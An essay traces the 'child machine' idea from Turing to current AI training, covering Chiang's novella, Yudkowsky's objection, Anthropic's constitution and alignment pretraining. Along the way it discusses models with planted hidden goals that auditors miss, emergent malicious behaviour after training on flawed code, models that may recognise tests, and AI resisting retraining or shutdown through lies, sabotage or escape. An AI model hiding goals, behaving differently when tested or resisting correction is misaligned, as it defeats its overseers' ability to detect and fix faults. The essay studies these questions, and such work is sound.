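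Partial prediction is therefore enough for work that somebody checks and can undo, but not for the cases Wiener warned about, where the harm comes before anyone can intervene. In those cases a trainer needs evidence that a dangerous tendency is absent, and present tools are better at finding signs of a fault than at ruling one out. Marks told VentureBeat that if people who are very good at finding hidden goals search a model and find none, "that will provide some assurance". How much assurance depends on how often they find deliberately planted goals, and the best method in AuditBench missed 42 per cent of them.

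## From educating machines to bringing them up

Auditors plant hidden aims and secret loyalties in language models. These would be faults of character in a person, and a model can have them and still do excellent work. Turing's course of education would not have prevented such faults, because he proposed no moral education. He wanted to teach a machine skills, obedience to instructions, and conversation good enough to pass for a human's.

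### Right and wrong in Turing's lessons

In his 1950 paper, Turing listed things that people say no machine will ever do, including "be kind", "tell right from wrong", fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people believed this mainly because the machines they had seen were ugly and could each do only one narrow job. He then discussed several of the items separately but did not return to kindness or right and wrong. He came closest when he said a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might make it harder for people and machines to be friends.

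The lessons in the last section of Turing's 1950 paper are about homework, syllogisms, chess and English. The machine in the homework example accepts everything its teacher says, so it behaves well only if the teacher does. In 1947 Turing had said that a machine needs contact with people so that it can adapt to their standards. These could include moral standards, but his example was chess.

The imitation game even rewards dishonesty. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Gonçalves argues that child machines, raised like children, would naturally learn to deceive, and would do it when they had to prove their intelligence. A lie in the game does no harm, because the interrogator knows that one of the players is trying to fool him. But a machine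 that had practised lying would also need to learn when not to lie, and Turing did not plan to teach it that.

This is easy to excuse in 1950, when a badly brought-up computer could do little worse than print offensive text. But in his 1951 lecture Turing expected machines to take control at some stage and still did not suggest teaching them to treat people well, which is harder to excuse.

### Michie's educable person

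In 2001 Michie, in *Return of the Imitation Game*, reviewed progress on the child machine. Turing had told Newman in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, so Michie reckoned that the field was about half-way. He divided the project into three steps:

1. Accumulate a range of general tools for acquiring knowledge.
2. Integrate them into a "person" who understands enough language to learn from examples and explanations.
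3. Educate this person, a little at a time, in many subjects.

Michie thought the first step was going well. In chess endgames and molecular chemistry, learning programs had already gone beyond their expert tutors. He thought the second step depended on small talk, which AI researchers had neglected. People chat to keep up rapport, and he doubted that a teacher could get far with a pupil without it.

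Michie also questioned Turing's hope that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and asked whether they should instead co-operate with men and women. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, reasons flawlessly, but Michie was uneasy at the thought of having to bargain or relax with it.

Michie and Sammut built a program called Sophie to guide visitors round a computing exhibition at the Powerhouse Museum in Sydney. It chose its replies using hand-written rules that matched patterns in what people typed. A research assistant found an early version, which only presented the exhibits, boring. She was delighted with the program after they changed it so that the conversation could move to family and hobbies and back again. In a small pilot test, students gave average ratings of 3.3 for "friendly" and 3.4 for "intelligent", where 3 meant "mostly", but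 only 1.9 for "human".

The program Sophie told visitors about growing up on a farm in Pennsylvania, though it had had no childhood and could not yet learn from them. It therefore tested whether people like chatting to a machine, but not whether a pupil needs rapport to learn. To support the claim that learning requires rapport, Michie relied on children with autism, whom he called "almost unteachable". That description is false, and Proudfoot reports that these children seem to respond better to robot teachers than to human ones.

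Michie wanted the machine to have a consistent personality, including hopes, jokes and prejudices, so that people could get on with it, but he did not say that the personality had to be good. His proposal added a relationship between people and the machine to Turing's 1951 scheme, in which the schoolmaster needed only a typewriter and two keys.

### Blue Gamma's digients

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2010) combined the relationship with the question of values. He imagined a company called Blue Gamma that sells "digients", talking software pets that live in a virtual world. A new digient knows practically nothing. It first learns to see, to move its limbs and to predict how solid objects behave. This takes a few months of the digient's own time, which the company runs in about a week. After that it has to learn language and social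 behaviour from people, at normal speed. Blue Gamma sells digients that can learn and leaves the customers to teach them, rather than trying to program in what they should know.

Ana, a former zookeeper, trains Blue Gamma's own digients with praise, food pellets and pats on the head, but the company also selects for character. Whenever a digient seems especially resentful of Ana or the others, she reports it, and the company excludes its genome from the next generation. This is close to the search for a good child machine that Turing proposed in 1950, except that Blue Gamma selects for temperament as well as teachability.

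The company also restores its pupils to an earlier state, as Turing allowed his mechanic to do in 1951. Shortly before the launch, one digient bumps into something and swears, having picked up the word from a trainer. Blue Gamma returns all the digients to their state of three days earlier, so they lose everything they have learned since, including how to roll down a hill. Turing's mechanic would restore an earlier state to repair a fault, but the reset in the novella also deprives the digients of something they had enjoyed.

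Blue Gamma later closes, and a few owners keep raising their digients for years while the virtual world around them empties. One digient wants to make a risky decision about his own future, and his owner has to judge whether he is mature enough to make it.

Chiang explained his reasons in interviews. He told Boing Boing (2010) that science fiction usually assumes two miracles: that software is as capable as a human brain, and that it is useful as soon as someone switches it on. In one of Arthur C. Clarke's novels, HAL begins by saying that it is ready for its first lesson. Chiang pointed out that no newborn could say this, because learning English and what a lesson is takes a great deal of experience. Once people had trained one AI they might be able to copy it, but somebody would still have to spend years training the first.

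In *WBBT Stop*, Bond asked Chiang why the novella seemed to be as much about parenthood as about robots. Chiang answered that training an AI would almost inevitably resemble raising a child. Children learn what love is, who has power and how to settle conflicts, often from what adults do rather than what they say. An AI with serious responsibilities would need good answers to the same questions. He expected it would need the equivalent of good parenting to get them, and did not think it would get them "by loading the works of Kant into a computer's memory".

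Chiang was partly wrong. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, including about Kant, without anyone raising them, and they can discuss love and power fluently. But his argument about parenting still applies to acting on good values, which is different from being able to discuss them.

Chiang also thought about what a teacher owes a pupil. While preparing the novella, he read about Lucy, a chimpanzee whose teachers had brought her up among people and taught her sign language. When they could not find a sanctuary for her, they sent her to Africa. Janis Carter, a graduate student, went with her for a few weeks but stayed for years, teaching her to find food. Lucy could not adapt and died. In *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, Yeh quotes him as saying that a parent and a child owe each other very different things, which makes it hard to decide what is fair. Turing never discussed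 what should happen to the child machine when the experiment was over.

### Who took the idea from Turing

Michie took the child machine directly from Turing, but it is less clear whether Chiang did. The novella's back-cover blurb, which Strange Horizons and Gizmodo both quote, begins with Turing's suggestion of giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English. In the two interviews of 2010, Chiang did not mention Turing and traced his view to the failure of attempts to program knowledge into machines. Somebody evidently noticed the resemblance, but the blurb does not establish where Chiang got the idea.

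The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik starts from Turing. In Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she quotes his sentence about simulating a child's mind and complains that everybody stops reading the paper after the first section. She and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later brought up Chiang's work in an interview about AI. Crockett asked Chiang about this in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, and he said it had surprised him. In *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, Belshaw quotes a passage from the same interview saying that nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were human, but that thinking about it offers an alternative to picturing them as slaves or masters.

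### The lever and the machinery

In 2008, two years before Chiang's novella, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, objected to plans for raising an AI in a loving family. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* begins with the plot of an old television show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pull out the lever that makes it do this, and take the lever back to their own ship, which can then do the same. But a real lever works only because of the machinery it is connected to.

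Yudkowsky argued that loving parents tend to raise kind children because children have evolved to respond to kind treatment by becoming kind. A response that varies with the environment needs more built-in machinery than one that is always the same, he argued, so an AI without that machinery might learn nothing about kindness from being treated kindly. McCarthy had made a similar argument about what a baby needs to learn about objects.

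The objection is correct for a simple learner such as Turing's P-type machine, because constant kindness would only make permanent whatever the machine happened to do first.

Language models provide a reply, because they learn a lot about how people of different characters behave before anyone tries to give them a character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which people asked for help with programming and were given code with security flaws, without being told about the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The training did not have this effect when the people in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a class on computer security. The code was just as flawed in both cases, so the model must have been sensitive to what writing it implied about the writer.

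A language model does have some internal structure that teaching can act on, and it came from human writing instead of evolution. But nobody designed that structure or can yet say what a lesson will change beyond what it was meant to teach.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character it wants them to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell is its main author. Anthropic uses the text in training, and Claude helps produce training examples based on it. Turing had compared the US Constitution with a machine's unchangeable rules. Anthropic's document, however, consists mostly of explanations, and the company expects to revise it.

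The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass killing. Otherwise Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation and training a model on them may teach it more than intended. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this is no use to the person, might conclude that it is the sort of thing that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Betley's results make this a reasonable worry.

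The people behind the constitution have described the work as a kind of upbringing. Askell told *Time* that it was like realising your six-year-old is a genius, and that you have to be honest because the child will see through anything else. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, likened the document to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. They were talking about parents and character, and there is no sign that they got the idea from Turing.

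On honesty, Anthropic wants almost the opposite of what the imitation game rewards. Claude should not tell even white lies, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. It may still play a role if the user has asked it to, so it could presumably play the imitation game with a willing interrogator.

Anthropic also judges whether a machine has grown up by trust, whereas Turing in 1948 judged it by ability and considered a machine grown up when it no longer needed interference. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction, because training may have given Claude bad values without Claude or anyone else noticing. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic intends to allow more independence as people find better ways to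 establish trust.

A parent might treat an adolescent similarly. But human children come of age on a fixed date, whether or not their parents think they are ready, while Anthropic decides for itself when to trust Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it has far more information and power than Claude, and that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Blue Gamma also raised its digients under commercial pressure, and rolled them back so that it could sell them on time.

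### Mothers, families and early reading

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reversed the roles of parent and child by comparing AI to a mother and people to her baby. He told a conference in Las Vegas that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care for people after it had become much more intelligent than they are. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

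Hinton's proposal takes account of Yudkowsky's objection by starting with the machinery instead of the upbringing. But evolution produced a mother's instincts, and nobody knows how to write them into a program. A baby's control over its mother is also very limited. It can make her get up in the night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. And babies grow up, whereas under Hinton's proposal people would depend on their machines permanently.

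James Mazzu wanted people to remain the parents of AI. In *Supertrust* (2024) he argued that AI systems learn from what people write about them, and that much of this writing is about keeping them under permanent control. He expected a highly intelligent system to conclude that it could not trust people. He proposed giving AI examples of trust between parents and children during pretraining, and treating safety controls as temporary, as they are in a family. He tested the attitudes of an existing model, so his results could not show that the new method works.

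*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, provides some evidence that the text a model is first trained on affects how it behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about good behaviour reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later stages of training weakened this effect but did not eliminate it. The result supports Mazzu's view that pretraining shapes a model's attitudes, but the researchers did not test whether examples from family life would help.

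In *Raising AI* (2025), the computer scientist De Kai argues that AI systems learn from how people behave online, so all of us are already bringing them up, mostly without thinking about it. This is a fair description of where the training text comes from, but someone whose old forum posts end up in a training collection cannot watch how the system responds and try something else, as a parent can with a child.

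### Programming as procreation

Some critics object to the child machine itself. They argue that Turing's paper treats programming as a substitute for procreation, with the "fathers of AI" as the parents, and that this is one of several damaging ideas the field took from the paper.

Turing's text gives them some support. In answer to a religious objection, he wrote that people who build thinking machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than people who have children. But elsewhere in the paper he tried to distinguish building machines from producing people. He wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" from the machines allowed in the imitation game, and considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex. He rejected this rule because engineers might still be able to grow a whole person from a single skin cell. He thought this would deserve the highest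 praise, but that people would not regard it as constructing a thinking machine.

The adults in Turing's last section are a teacher and an experimenter. The child has no parents, and Turing did not present the programmer as its father. The critics could say more about this. By the time a schoolmaster met a real pupil in 1950, somebody, usually the mother, had spent years feeding the child, holding it and talking to it. This care belongs to the "other experience" that Turing left out of his plan.

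The same critics complain that Turing ignored the physical side of computing. He did argue that it makes no theoretical difference whether a computer runs on electricity, since Babbage's engine was to be mechanical. Gonçalves defends him by citing a 1925 letter in which Turing said he liked to make things "with the least waste in energy". Turing was about thirteen then and cannot have had electronic computers in mind.

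### The children who fail

The comparison with upbringing changes what the adult is trying to do at almost every stage of Turing's scheme.

| | Turing's education | Upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Ability, obedience and human-like conversation | Good character as well as ability |
| The adult | A teacher who may be a stranger to the machine | A parent with duties to the child |
| When the pupil has grown up | It no longer needs interference | People can trust it with more independence |
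| If the pupil turns out badly | The experimenter tries another design | The parent goes on bringing it up |

The comparison fits current practice worst in the last row of the table. AI companies behave more like Turing's experimenter than like parents, because they compare several candidates and go back to an earlier saved version when training goes wrong. Choosing among candidates may shape a model's character as much as teaching does, and it has its own risks. For example, the candidate that behaves best in a company's tests could be one that has learned to recognise a test.

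Anthropic has moved a little closer to a parent's position. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. The promise does not cover all the candidates it trains and discards.

If models turn out to have interests of their own, discarding them will need a justification, and Turing gave none. But being able to discard a model is also a safeguard that no parent has. A company that finds a hidden aim in a model can withdraw it and start again from a version saved before the training that caused the aim. A company that thought of the model as its child might hesitate to do so.
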